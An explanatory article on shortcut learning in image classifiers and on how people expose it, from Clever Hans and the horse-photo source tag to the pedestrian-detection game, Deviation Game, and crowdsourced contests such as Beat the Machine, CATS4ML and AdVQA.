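# Testing vision models for shortcut learning by having people try to fool them

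## What a shortcut is and how a person can expose one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a set of categories, such as "horse", "car" or "boat". Most classifiers learn to do this from examples, but they do not always learn what their developers intended. A model may recognize builders by their hard hats, or cows by the grass they stand on. It will score well as long as those cues appear with the right category, and fail when they do not. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One way to expose it is to have people try to fool the model. They can hide the hat, put it on someone who is not a builder, or search for any picture that the model gets wrong and other people get right.

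Here, a cue is any feature of an image or video that changes a model's output. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test data but relies on a cue other than the intended one, so it fails when one cue appears without the other.

### Why a good test score does not rule out a shortcut

To build a classifier, developers collect pictures and label each one, usually by asking people what it shows. They then split the collection at random into a training set and a test set. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that convert pixel values into a score for each label, until the right label gets the highest score for most of the training pictures. The test pictures are not used in training. The model's accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly.

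The random split protects against memorisation, since a model that had merely stored its training pictures would do badly on new ones. It doesn't protect against shortcuts, because both sets come from the same source and contain the same accidental patterns. If nine in ten of the cows in one set stand on grass, about nine in ten do so in the other. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the model receives only images and labels, with no account of what defines each category. The model tends to learn the shortcut when it is easier to learn, or less noisy, than the intended feature.

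Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy example. They trained a small neural network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training set the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. A model could therefore reach the right answer by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels. The paper sorts decision rules into levels, according to how far they carry:

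| Decision rule | Training pictures | Test pictures from the same source | Systematically different pictures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Fails | Fails | Fails | Answer "star" whenever a white pixel appears |
| Overfitting solution | Works | Fails | Fails | Memorise the individual drawings |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails | Go by location, or count white pixels |
| Intended solution | Works | Works | Works | Go by shape |

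The network had learned to classify the pictures by the location of the objects, so it did very well on test pictures from the same source but fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other positions. The same-source test could not have revealed this, because shape, location and pixel count all lead to the right answers there. Moving the objects exposed the location rule, but a model that counted white pixels could have passed that test and failed only when the sizes changed. A new set of pictures therefore exposes a shortcut only if it changes the feature that the shortcut relies on.

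People decide which rule a model is meant to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of birds photographed over land or water. The background is a distraction if the task is to recognise the bird by its own features, but it is relevant evidence if the task is to go by habitat. The survey defines a correlation as spurious if it links the right answer to a feature that is not relevant to the task. A shortcut exists when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, so finding such a correlation in a set of pictures does not establish that the model uses it. Some spurious correlations come from the world, such as the one between cows and grass. Others come from the way somebody gathered the pictures, for example when all the photographs of one category carry a photographer's signature.

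Larger models have not removed the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with short written descriptions. One of their tests, UrbanCars, uses composed pictures in which the model has to tell city cars from country cars while the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may suggest the wrong answer. Car type, background and object give eight combinations, and a model's score is its accuracy on the combination it handles worst. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for object recognition, did not reveal how much two of the models differed on this measure. They scored 83.1 and 83.0 per cent on ImageNet but 86.4 and 31.2 per cent on UrbanCars. The number of parameters did not predict the UrbanCars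 score (a rank correlation of 0.05), while the amount of training data did to some extent (0.41). A low score is not proof of a shortcut, since a model that favours one answer whatever the picture shows would also do badly on some combinations.

### The horse and the source tag

A model that is right for the wrong reasons is also called a "Clever Hans", after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out its answers with a forefoot. In *Clever Hans*, published in English in 1911, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he worked out what the horse was doing.

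Pfungst began by varying what the questioner knew. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8 per cent of 49 trials when nobody present had seen the card. The information had to be coming from the people around him, so Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 per cent of 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in 6 per cent of 35 trials in which he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so their discomfort could not explain the difference.

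The cue was a movement of the head. After putting a question, people leaned slightly forward to watch the horse's foot, and when the taps reached the right number they gave a small upward jerk, without being aware of it. Leaning forward started the tapping and the jerk stopped it. (Some later accounts, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* among them, speak of facial expressions, but the original report puts the signal in the head.)

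Pfungst confirmed this by controlling the movements himself. If he stayed upright, Hans did not respond, whatever the question. When he lowered his head a little, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 tests, whether or not Pfungst had asked anything. When he told Hans to add 3 and 4 but did not move until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results.

A century later Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an image classifier that behaved in much the same way. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small local patterns in each area of a picture and applies a simple linear rule to the summary. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. Its average precision on horses, which measures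 how reliably a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.45 per cent. A deep neural network that the researchers used for comparison did about as well, at 81.60 per cent.

The researchers then computed heatmaps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the output. The horse and rider stood out in the neural network's heatmap, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which held a copyright tag naming the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the benchmark carried such a tag, and no one had noticed the flaw for almost a decade.

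Editing the pictures confirmed the suspicion. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's output stayed virtually the same. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse in this picture only after they added the tag.

These demonstrations on individual pictures show that the tag can decide the output. Measuring how often it does requires many pictures, and the result is the flip rate, the share of pictures the model had right that it gets wrong after an alteration. The tag cannot account for the classifier's whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures lack it. For many of those, the classifier relied on hurdles and other parts of the show ring. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute these shortcuts partly to the small, uniform training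 set and partly to the classifier's design, which treats areas of the picture separately and so makes it easy to give weight to one corner. The neural network had first been trained on the larger ImageNet collection, but it used a shortcut too. One of its cues for recognising aeroplanes was the plain blue padding at the edges of the picture.

Both investigations use the same two interventions. A suppression test removes or hides a suspected cue while the true answer stays the same, as when the questioner keeps his head still or an editor cuts out the tag. An imitation test adds or fakes the cue where the true answer does not call for it, as when the questioner nods without asking a question or an editor puts the tag on a picture of a car. Suppression alone is inconclusive, because any alteration may damage a picture enough to cause an error. An imitation test lets testers predict a specific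 error, and damage would seldom make a model mistake a car for a horse. Testers can also make a control change, which is an alteration of similar size and strangeness that leaves the suspected cue alone. The trials in which Hans wore blinders but could see the questioner served that purpose. For the tag, testers could cut a patch of the same size from another corner.

### Visible changes and computed perturbations

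Much of the research on fooling vision models instead concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. In vision, an adversarial example is usually a photograph with a small computed change to its pixels. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual calculation. The attacker picks a wrong category and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the probability the model gives it. In symbols, the attacker looks for an altered picture X′ that minimises −log P(wrong category | X′), while the largest change to any pixel equals a fixed limit ε. This limit can be very low. In a well-known case, a model labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

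Many methods for making adversarial examples need the model's architecture and parameters to compute how to change each pixel, although a perturbation computed for one model often fools others. A person trying to fool a model usually sees only its outputs, and changes things that people can see and name, such as a hat, a tag, a background or a way of moving. When the attempt succeeds, the change suggests an explanation in ordinary words, which a pattern of pixel noise does not. But people try only what occurs to them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are partly a result of shortcut learning, because the perturbations alter patterns that help to predict the label in the data but that people cannot see. If they are right, there are some shortcuts that people cannot find by eye.

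The line between what fools a model and what fools a person is not perfectly sharp. Elsayed and colleagues showed pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and found that perturbations designed to fool a group of ten models also influenced what the people reported. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down. But the perturbations were meant to be small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the original object.

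### What the tester cannot see

Most vision models are opaque classifiers, meaning that users see their outputs but not the reasons for them. An explanation method, such as the heatmaps that revealed the source tag, shows which parts or features of an input a model appears to use. The tag went unnoticed for a long time, which is evidence that ordinary use and test scores do not reveal such a cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues go further and take this as clear evidence that observing a model from outside does not work. But people who were trying to fool the classifier might have found the tag, and careful watching was enough in the case of Hans.

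A model may be highly confident even when it is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues describe an abstract pattern that looks nothing like an instrument to people, but that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty. A very large number of images produce this answer, including some that look to people like white noise, aeroplanes or cats. An error made with high confidence is an unknown unknown, and a hospital or factory that sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer will not catch it.

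The model may also be right and the label wrong. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) stress that labels are training targets, mostly assigned by human annotators, and do not necessarily match reality. ImageNet gives each picture a single label even when it shows several objects. When other researchers rebuilt ImageNet using the original procedure, they got very different datasets depending on how much agreement they required between annotators.

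The correct label is harder to be sure of when people alter pictures by hand. A cat is presumably still recognisable after someone adds a faint perturbation, but a horse mostly hidden behind a fence may not be. People who did not make the input therefore say what it shows, to confirm that the model is wrong and not the label. A fooling example is an input that a person made or chose, that the model gets wrong and that other people get right. The fooling rate is the number of fooling examples divided by the number of attempts.

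Investigators first look for failures through play, contests or software. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this search by comparing the pictures a model ranks highest for a word with the whole collection. For the word "person", smiling faces were about 12 percentage points more common among one model's top-ranked faces than in the collection. This is a lead, since nobody has yet added or removed a smile to see how the model responds. Investigators then name the cue they suspect, test it by suppression and imitation, and judge whether a shortcut best explains the result. If it does, they repair the model and test it again.

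## Letting people play against a model

People can make inputs that nobody has collected, so they can find failures that a program searching an existing collection of pictures cannot. In open-ended play, organisers give players a goal, such as crossing a room without a camera recognising them as a person, and let them choose how to reach it. The organisers do not need to suspect a particular cue beforehand, so players may find failures that no list of planned tests would include. In Freethink's *You win this street game by getting “hit” by a self-driving car*, Daniel Coppen, who co-designed one such game, gives children in costume, people carrying boxes and people in wheelchairs as examples of pedestrians who are hard to anticipate.

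Organisers make several choices that affect what they can learn. The goal they set determines which errors players look for. Players trying to disappear will find cases where the model misses a person, while players trying to pass for an object will find cases where it mislabels one. Organisers can show players the model's output as they act, or tell them only at the end whether they have won. A referee has to confirm, among other things, that the input shows what the player says it shows. Organisers also decide what to record, and they need consent that covers each later use of the recording.

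### Hiding from a person detector

The best-known story of this kind comes from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose Squad X programme was developing sensors to warn a small infantry unit of people approaching. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day they played against it, and any Marine who could touch the system's robot without being detected would win.

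All eight Marines won, according to Phil Root, the DARPA official who described the exercise to Scharre. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked up holding a stripped fir tree. Task & Purpose describes only these five Marines' methods. The Marines had an advantage that few players have, because they had supplied the training data and knew that it showed people walking. Root says they won because the system had learned to detect only people walking.

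This is plausible, but the story cannot confirm it. It passed from Root to Scharre to the press, and no data from the exercise appear to be public. It is unclear from the retellings whether the system could still detect a Marine who walked normally across the same ground on the seventh day. If it could not, the tricks may have had little to do with the result. Eight attempts are also a small sample, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the results do not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

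The somersaults are more informative than the cardboard box, because they changed how the Marines moved but left their bodies in view. A box may hide a person completely, so a detector that misses that person has not necessarily learned the wrong rule.

*Testing AI Pedestrian Detection* (2019) describes a classroom contest in which four teams of high school students were each asked for up to five ways to appear on video without a detector recognising a person. A team earned a point if somebody stood visibly 4 metres from the camera and went undetected for at least five seconds. The ideas had to differ, so a team could use partial covering only once. Teams also had to write down each test case, such as "Person holds paper in front of face". These rules produced a count of attempts, some variety, and a record of what each player meant to change.

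Some teams scored five out of five. Two weeks earlier, other groups of students had scored at most two. The successful teams may have been more inventive, but the lighting had also changed, from artificial light to sunlight coming in from one side. The detector also missed some students who were standing in a normal pose. The flip rate excludes cases where the detector would have missed the player anyway, because the disguise didn't cause the miss. In a classroom, the organiser could have each student stand normally in the same spot before every attempt, and discard the attempt if the detector misses them.

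### Crossing the road with a live score

Coppen and the artist Tomo Kihara built a more elaborate version for the public. Kihara had the idea after he saw a computer fail to recognise a man as human because a child was riding on his back. Their game, *How (not) to get hit by a self-driving car*, opened in Bristol in July 2023 and has since travelled to other cities. Players try to cross a marked area in view of a camera. According to Ars Electronica's *How (not) to get hit by a self-driving car*, a large screen shows the players, each with a percentage for how confident the system is that they are a pedestrian. Anyone whose percentage rises above a set limit loses. A game lasts one to three minutes, according to the Asian Art Museum's *How (not) to get hit by a self-driving car*, and several people can play at once.

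The game uses a Single Shot Detector (SSD), a common type of object detector. The classroom contest used a version made for mobile devices. An SSD passes each picture through a neural network once and returns a set of boxes, each with a category and a score. A player therefore wins by keeping the "person" score low all the way across.

*I learned how to trick self-driving cars at a San Francisco museum* (Council, 2024) describes a reporter's half-hour of attempts to fool the detector. Jumping, dancing and an irregular walk from the film *Dune* all failed. He won by shuffling forward in a squat behind a stop sign, although the system labelled him "Fire" at one point. Crawling also seemed to work. In Kotaku's *Toss Yourself In Front Of A Moving Car*, the writer wore one traffic cone on the head and one on each arm and hopped with both legs together, but the detector recognised a person within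 seconds. Stealth Optional's *IRL safety game tasks civilians with not getting hit by self-driving cars* describes footage in which players usually score about 75 per cent, but their scores drop sharply when they move oddly or hide behind objects. Bicycles, cones and boxes all helped, and one woman crossed undetected with two pushchairs.

These accounts suggest that an upright body may matter more than a visible head, since covering their head with the cones didn't help the Kotaku writer. But when Council won, he had changed both his posture and what the camera could see of him. He does not report squatting in the open or walking upright behind the sign, which would separate the two effects. Players have no reason to make such comparisons once they have found something that works, so investigators have to make them afterwards.

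A winning player sees the message "You win, but a self-driving car would have hit you," but a win shows only that one detector, with one camera and one limit, missed somebody. The makers' remarks do not support taking the message literally. Kihara told Council that Waymo and Cruise cars used both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Hackaday reports that both makers think cars with lidar and other advanced sensors are much harder to fool. Tesla relies on cameras, as the game does, but the makers told Freethink that they did not know for certain whether any car developer used SSD. A car may also stop for an object it has not identified as a person, and Council points out that real self-driving cars avoid stop signs and other props as well as people. Kihara once tried and failed to trick a Waymo into bumping him.

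### What players learn from a live score

A player who can see the score can run many small experiments in one crossing. She bends her knees and watches whether the percentage falls. If it does, she stays low and tries another change. This resembles the way an adversarial example is calculated step by step, though with far fewer steps.

She learns much less from a bare win or loss. If the limit is 50 per cent, a disguise that peaks at 51 per cent and one that peaks at 99 per cent both lose, so she cannot tell that the first nearly worked. She also does not know when she lost, unless the game stops as soon as she loses. To learn which part of a disguise matters, she has to repeat the whole attempt with one part missing.

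The live score can mislead players. Council noticed that the computer's confidence rose as he got closer to the camera. If a player crouches while walking forward, her posture and distance change together, and one may mask the effect of the other. Scores can also vary between video frames without any deliberate change. A player can guard against both problems by staying in one spot and alternating between two postures. If the score falls each time she crouches and recovers each time she stands up, distance and chance are unlikely explanations.

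Following the score may also narrow the search. It encourages players to make small improvements to what they are already doing, but a cardboard box may have no effect until it covers most of the body. The accounts of the DARPA exercise do not mention a live score. The Marines seem to have worked from a theory of what the system had learned, and they used complete disguises that players watching a score might never have tried.

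Whether to show players the model's score depends on what the organisers want to know. Seeing the score helps players find cues, but it also teaches them how to fool the model, so their success may overstate how easily a stranger could evade the same model in use, where the score isn't shown. Organisers could instead record the score without showing it, and later match each drop to the video. Nobody appears to have compared these arrangements in any of the games, so the differences described here are inferred from the designs, not measured.

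### Making human recognition part of the rules

In the DARPA exercise and the pedestrian game, the detector's output alone decided who won. A fooling example also needs to be confirmed by people who judge it from what the model received. Spectators already know that a person is there, because they have seen the player walk in and pick up the stop sign or, at the DARPA exercise, could hear the giggling under the box. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* quotes a passage from Scharre's book that describes the Marines' methods as "simple tricks, which a human would have easily seen through". That is probably true of the somersaults, but it is the opinion of someone who already knew that a person was there.

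Organisers can add a human check afterwards by showing the video from the detector's own camera, without the sound or the displayed score, to people who were not present. They should ask an open question, such as what is moving in the picture, because asking whether there is a person suggests the answer. Some clips should show ordinary walkers, and others should show props moving with nobody behind them. Otherwise a viewer who answers "a person" every time would appear perfectly accurate. A clip counts as a fooling example if these viewers recognise a person during the stretch that the detector missed.

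In *Deviation Game*, made by Tomo Kihara and Playfool (Coppen and Saki Maruyama), two to six people play together against an image-recognition model. It entered early access, which lets customers buy a game before it is finished, on 12 December 2025, according to its makers' press kit. The game's page on Steam, an online games shop, explains that one player picks a secret prompt such as "Flamingo" and draws it, then the other players and the model guess what the drawing shows. The players win if people guess correctly and the model does not, and they lose if the model guesses correctly. Because winning requires a correct guess from a person, an unrecognisable scribble wins nothing even though it fools the model.

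The makers arrived at this rule in stages. Civic Creative Base Tokyo describes a demonstration from the project's development in 2022 and 2023 in which people had to guess the drawing before the AI did, so a drawing could win even if the model would have recognised it a few seconds later. In a later version, outdraw.AI, everyone guessed after the drawing was complete. This version used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, according to Google's *Outdraw.AI*, and the makers later renamed it *Deviation Game*. The idea predates the project. In the research game *iNNk* (2020), players had to pass a secret code word to each other through drawings without a neural network deciphering it.

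The check in *Deviation Game* is weaker than one with independent viewers. The guessers are often friends of the person drawing, and may recognise a private joke that nobody else would understand. They can also see the person's face while they guess. In outdraw.AI, one correct human guess was enough for a drawing to pass. If each of five guessers independently has a 30 per cent chance of recognising a drawing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, so the group would usually pass a drawing that most people cannot recognise. *Deviation Game* gives the model several guesses too, depending on the number of players. This makes the contest fairer but does not show that people in general would recognise the drawing. For research, organisers could show the winning drawings to strangers and keep those that a majority can name.

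Even a validated drawing does not reveal much about the cue behind the error. The pedestrian game has a natural comparison in the same player walking upright, but a drawing starts from a blank page and has no such comparison. The model may also miss a drawing because it depends on a pun or a local custom that the model does not know. The player could first draw a plain flamingo that the model recognises, and then change the neck, the legs or the pose one at a time. The short explanation that the model returns with its guess may suggest where to start, but investigators should test it, because a sensible explanation may not reflect how the model reached the guess.

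### What the games record

Calculating the fooling rate requires a count of all attempts, including the unsuccessful ones. The published descriptions of the pedestrian game cover only the footage of winners, who can agree to share it in anonymised form or have it deleted immediately. The Kotaku writer saw several winners run out of time before choosing, and the system then deleted their data by default. This sensibly protects people who have not decided, but it means that the remaining footage comes only from players who won, answered in time and agreed to share it. That footage can provide examples of the model failing, but it can't be used to work out how often the model fails. The organisers could solve most of this problem by keeping an anonymous tally of attempts, wins and losses, which does not require storing anyone's picture. Paid contests have a further reason to keep such a tally,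 because money depends on it.

A useful record would also include the score in each frame, the limit, the lighting, the player's distance from the camera and the exact model. Recording the model is especially important for *Deviation Game*, because its developers have been trying various models through OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many. A drawing that fools one model may not fool its replacement. If the developers pooled the wins without noting the model, the win rate would not describe any particular model.

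Consent has to cover everything the organisers plan to do with the footage. In the pedestrian game, the makers ask winners for permission to use their footage to train AI. That permission does not clearly cover showing the footage to strangers for a human check, or publishing it so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Anonymising the footage may also keep others from repeating the analysis exactly. The published pictures from the classroom contest have black boxes over the students' faces, so anyone who runs a detector on them is testing different inputs from the ones the students made. If the organisers have to delete the original video, they should run their tests on it first and save the scores.

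At the end of each session of *Deviation Game*, players choose whether the developers may keep their drawings for possible training, and the game deletes the drawings unless they agree. The game also has to send the drawings to an outside company, which runs the model. For the version that used Gemini, Tomo Kihara and Playfool's *Deviation Game Press Kit* cited Google's terms for paying customers, under which Google would not use the drawings. Developers who switch between models have to check each provider's terms.

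In 2023 the makers of the pedestrian game told Freethink that they were looking for research institutions to share their footage with. Neither that game nor *Deviation Game* appears to have a public dataset, published success rates, or a study from 2025 or 2026. *From Lab to Living Room*, MIT Media Lab's project page for *Deviation Game*, describes the aim of studying the behaviour and biases of AI through play and lists exhibitions up to March 2026, but gives no results. The developers plan to add a page of global statistics to the finished game. It could at least show how often players win, but researchers would need separate figures for each model and prompt to make much use of it.

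The lack of data matters most for the claims about who is at risk. Ars Electronica says the detector in the pedestrian game fails to recognise people such as small children and wheelchair users. This may well be right, but it can't be established from the wins of players in disguise. Organisers could test it by asking children and wheelchair users to cross without trying to hide, then comparing how often the detector misses them with how often it misses adults on foot at the same distance and in the same light.

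## Running contests and interactive testing tools

The games produced memorable failures but almost no counts. To collect many fooling examples, organisers recruit more people, let them see the model's outputs, reward them for mistakes that other people confirm, and record every attempt. The main studies of this kind date from 2011 to 2022, so the models are old, but the study designs are still useful because they show how much the reward affects which failures people look for.

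### Paying for confident mistakes

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people according to the size of the mistakes they found. The classifiers they tested worked on web pages, not pictures. One detected hate speech and the other adult content, so that advertisers could avoid those pages.

Checking random pages is a poor way to find the worst errors of a hate speech classifier. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of both hateful and harmless pages. Someone who checks 20,000 random pages will find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged, but only about one missed page of hate speech. Checking the pages on which the classifier is least certain finds errors faster, but misses the "unknown unknowns", the errors it makes with high confidence.

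The researchers therefore recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to submit the addresses of web pages that the classifier would misclassify. A worker earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier. Separate, trusted reviewers decided what each page contained.

The first version worked poorly because workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a verdict, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The researchers then showed them the classifier's output immediately, but workers sent harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged, because these were much easier to find than hate speech that it missed and paid the same. Some workers submitted random addresses and always insisted that the classifier was wrong.

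The researchers responded by splitting the task in two, one for each type of error. In the task for missed hate speech, the system could now reject any page that the classifier had clearly flagged, so workers gained nothing by disputing a correct answer. The researchers also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A page earned the full 50 cents if the classifier was wrong and close to 100 per cent confident, and proportionally less if it was 75 per cent confident. Workers also got a small bonus for pages that the classifier judged correctly but with little confidence.

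For comparison, reviewers did the usual quality check on a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. They found errors in 16 per cent of pages for the adult-content classifier and 9 per cent for the hate-speech classifier. Of the pages that workers submitted, more than 25 per cent and 27 per cent respectively were errors. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had classified as harmless with 100 per cent confidence. Most of the errors in the random sample were near misses.

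Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors the workers found were isolated or followed a pattern. They trained a new classifier only on those errors, and it learned to tell the missed offensive pages from the wrongly flagged harmless ones, so there was some pattern. The new classifier did badly on the errors from the random sample, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of failure. But some of the pattern may come from the workers, who may have used similar search terms or returned to the same sites.

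The study does not isolate the effect of the confidence bonus, because the researchers changed several parts of the design in succession. How steeply the bonus rises probably matters too. If an error at 60 per cent confidence pays 30 cents and one at 100 per cent pays 50 cents, a worker who can find two near misses in the time it takes to find one confident error will earn more from the near misses. An organiser who wants only unknown unknowns could pay nothing for errors below, say, 90 per cent confidence, but more searches would then go unrewarded and some workers would probably give up.

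### Searching a public collection of photographs

*Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) cites a 2015 follow-up to *Beat the Machine* among earlier efforts to find unknown unknowns. The paper announced CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), a public competition to find them in image classifiers. Participants searched Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs. A program had labelled the photographs, and people had checked only a small portion of the labels. Participants submitted a photograph paired with a label, such as "bird", "muffin" or "nurse", where they thought the classifier was wrong. A pair scored points if human raters disagreed with the average score that several models gave the label. The organisers did not allow altered photographs because they wanted failures that could occur in ordinary use.

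Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, later analysed the submissions. Ten people had submitted 10,668 different valid pairs, covering 23 labels. For each pair, 19 raters in the United States, India and Canada said whether the label applied to the photograph. Another 14 raters judged the 8,326 pairs on which a model disagreed with the majority or the raters disagreed among themselves. The researchers counted a verdict as clear if at least 66 per cent of the raters agreed.

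By this standard, the label clearly applied in 40.3 per cent of the pairs and clearly did not apply in 21.2 per cent. The other 38.5 per cent were ambiguous, so they cannot count as fooling examples, whatever the models answered. The researchers ran six Google classifiers from 2015 to 2022 on the 6,564 clear pairs. At least one classifier was wrong on 72.8 per cent of them, and all six were wrong on 710 pairs, or 10.8 per cent.

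The share of ambiguous pairs is high partly because of what the contest rewarded. People who look for photographs that confuse a model tend to find borderline examples of a category, which other people are unsure about too. Of the 2,781 pairs labelled "bird", 1,433 were ambiguous, including paintings, team mascots and whole roast chickens. "Chopsticks" caused much less disagreement, with 67 ambiguous pairs out of 877. Participants could also choose their own labels, and about a quarter of all the pairs were for "bird". An organiser could discourage borderline photographs by giving points only when a large majority of raters agree, and could discourage heavy use of one label by limiting the points for each.

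The wording of the human check also affected the result. The 19 raters were asked whether the label was in the image, while the 14 were shown a model's answer and asked whether it was correct. The two groups reached different verdicts on 35.8 per cent of the pairs they both judged. In nearly all of these cases, one group's verdict was ambiguous, and only 15 pairs got a clear yes from one group and a clear no from the other. Whether a borderline photograph counts as a fooling example can therefore depend on how the organisers word the question.

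The 14 raters also chose likely reasons for each error. Of the 710 pairs that fooled every model, 55 per cent had a substantial share of raters pointing to a visual resemblance, such as a bat that looks like a bird. The figure was 33 per cent for an unusual depiction and 30 per cent for a misleading background, and a pair could have several reasons. The background cases are the most promising places to look for shortcuts, because a model that confuses bats with birds may simply be bad at telling similar shapes apart. But the raters were guessing from the photographs, and nobody changed a background to see whether the model's answer changed. The analysis also doesn't account for how confident the models were, so some of the 710 may not be unknown unknowns.

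### Writing questions that a model gets wrong

A visual question-answering model takes a picture and a question, such as "How many cats are in the image?", and returns a short answer. In 2021 two groups published contests in which people tried to write questions that such a model would get wrong, without altering the pictures.

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the AdVQA dataset. The researchers recruited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with good approval records, showed them examples of valid and invalid questions, and admitted those who passed a quiz. Each worker looked at a photograph, typed a question and saw the answer from MoViE+MCAN, which had won a major question-answering competition in 2020. The worker could submit the task after fooling the model or trying ten questions. A question earned a bonus only if two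 other workers confirmed that it was valid and that the model's answer was wrong. A question was valid if a person could answer it from the picture but not without it, which ruled out "What is the capital of USA?"

In the final version of the dataset, workers asked 208,932 questions and claimed to have fooled the model with 40.94 per cent of them. Human checkers confirmed 75,571 fooling examples, or 36.17 per cent of all the questions, and rejected about 12 per cent of the claims. Finding an example took 203 seconds on average. Sheng and colleagues then sampled 46,807 of the confirmed questions, partly to keep the most active workers from dominating the dataset, and collected ten answers to each from other people.

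An answer to an AdVQA test question got full credit if at least three of ten people had given it, and partial credit if one or two had. People scored 89.01 per cent. Models that used both the picture and the question, and had not taken part in the contest, scored between 27.55 and 36.57 per cent, although most of them scored about 60 to 74 per cent on VQA v2, the standard set of questions. A model given only the question scored 30.24 per cent, and always giving the most common answer for the type of question scored 31.86 per cent.

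The dataset contains only questions that one strong model got wrong, so similar models are likely to get many of them wrong even if they use the pictures. Their wrong answers therefore don't show that they took the shortcut of ignoring the pictures and guessing from the wording. A better test for this shortcut would ask the same question about two similar pictures with different correct answers. The model with the highest score could read text in pictures, which suggests that some of the questions exposed a missing ability rather than a shortcut.

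Workers earned the same bonus for each success, so they had good reason to reuse whatever worked. Once a worker learns that the model can't count, asking "how many?" about every photograph pays better than looking for a new weakness. In an earlier, smaller version of AdVQA, 42 per cent of the test questions asked for a number, compared with 12 per cent in VQA v2. Many others were about text, such as a brand name or a sign.

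Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, ran their contest in three rounds and retrained the models between rounds on the questions collected so far. Workers had up to five tries to fool the model on each picture. Each question went to one of three models at random, to avoid collecting questions that exploited the weaknesses of a single model. If the worker judged the model's answer "definitely wrong", nine other people answered the question and said how confident they were. The researchers dropped questions that drew too few confident answers and no agreement.

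Workers judged the model wrong on 50.9 per cent of 243,000 questions, but the verified error rate was 38.1 per cent. Retraining did not make the models much harder to fool. The verified rate rose from 35.2 per cent in the first round to 49.0 per cent in the second, and workers needed less time for each success. Li and colleagues found that workers increasingly asked about counting, text and common sense, and they suspect that the workers learned faster than the models. The rate fell to 34.4 per cent in the third round, but the researchers had added film stills and pictures from social media, so the drop does not show that the models had improved.

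Scores on held-out questions were also discouraging. Training LXMERT, one of the models, on the questions from all three rounds raised its score on the contest's test questions from 19.31 to 24.13 per cent and hardly changed its score on VQA v2. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the text-only study on which Li and colleagues based theirs, had a better result. Its models, which had to judge whether one statement follows from another, became more robust from round to round.

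Newer models have not clearly solved these questions. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) tested PaliGemma-3B, a small model from Google. As released, it scored 30.46 per cent on AdVQA and 54.42 per cent on VQA v2. After they trained it further on VQA v2, it scored 49.82 and 86.29 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from learning to give the short answers that the scoring rule expects, but the model still scored 36 points lower on AdVQA than on VQA v2. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) also uses AdVQA as a test. There seem to be no public AdVQA scores for the leading models of 2026, and no public results from contests of this kind against them. A high score would be hard to interpret anyway, because the questions have been public since 2021 and newer models may have been trained on them.

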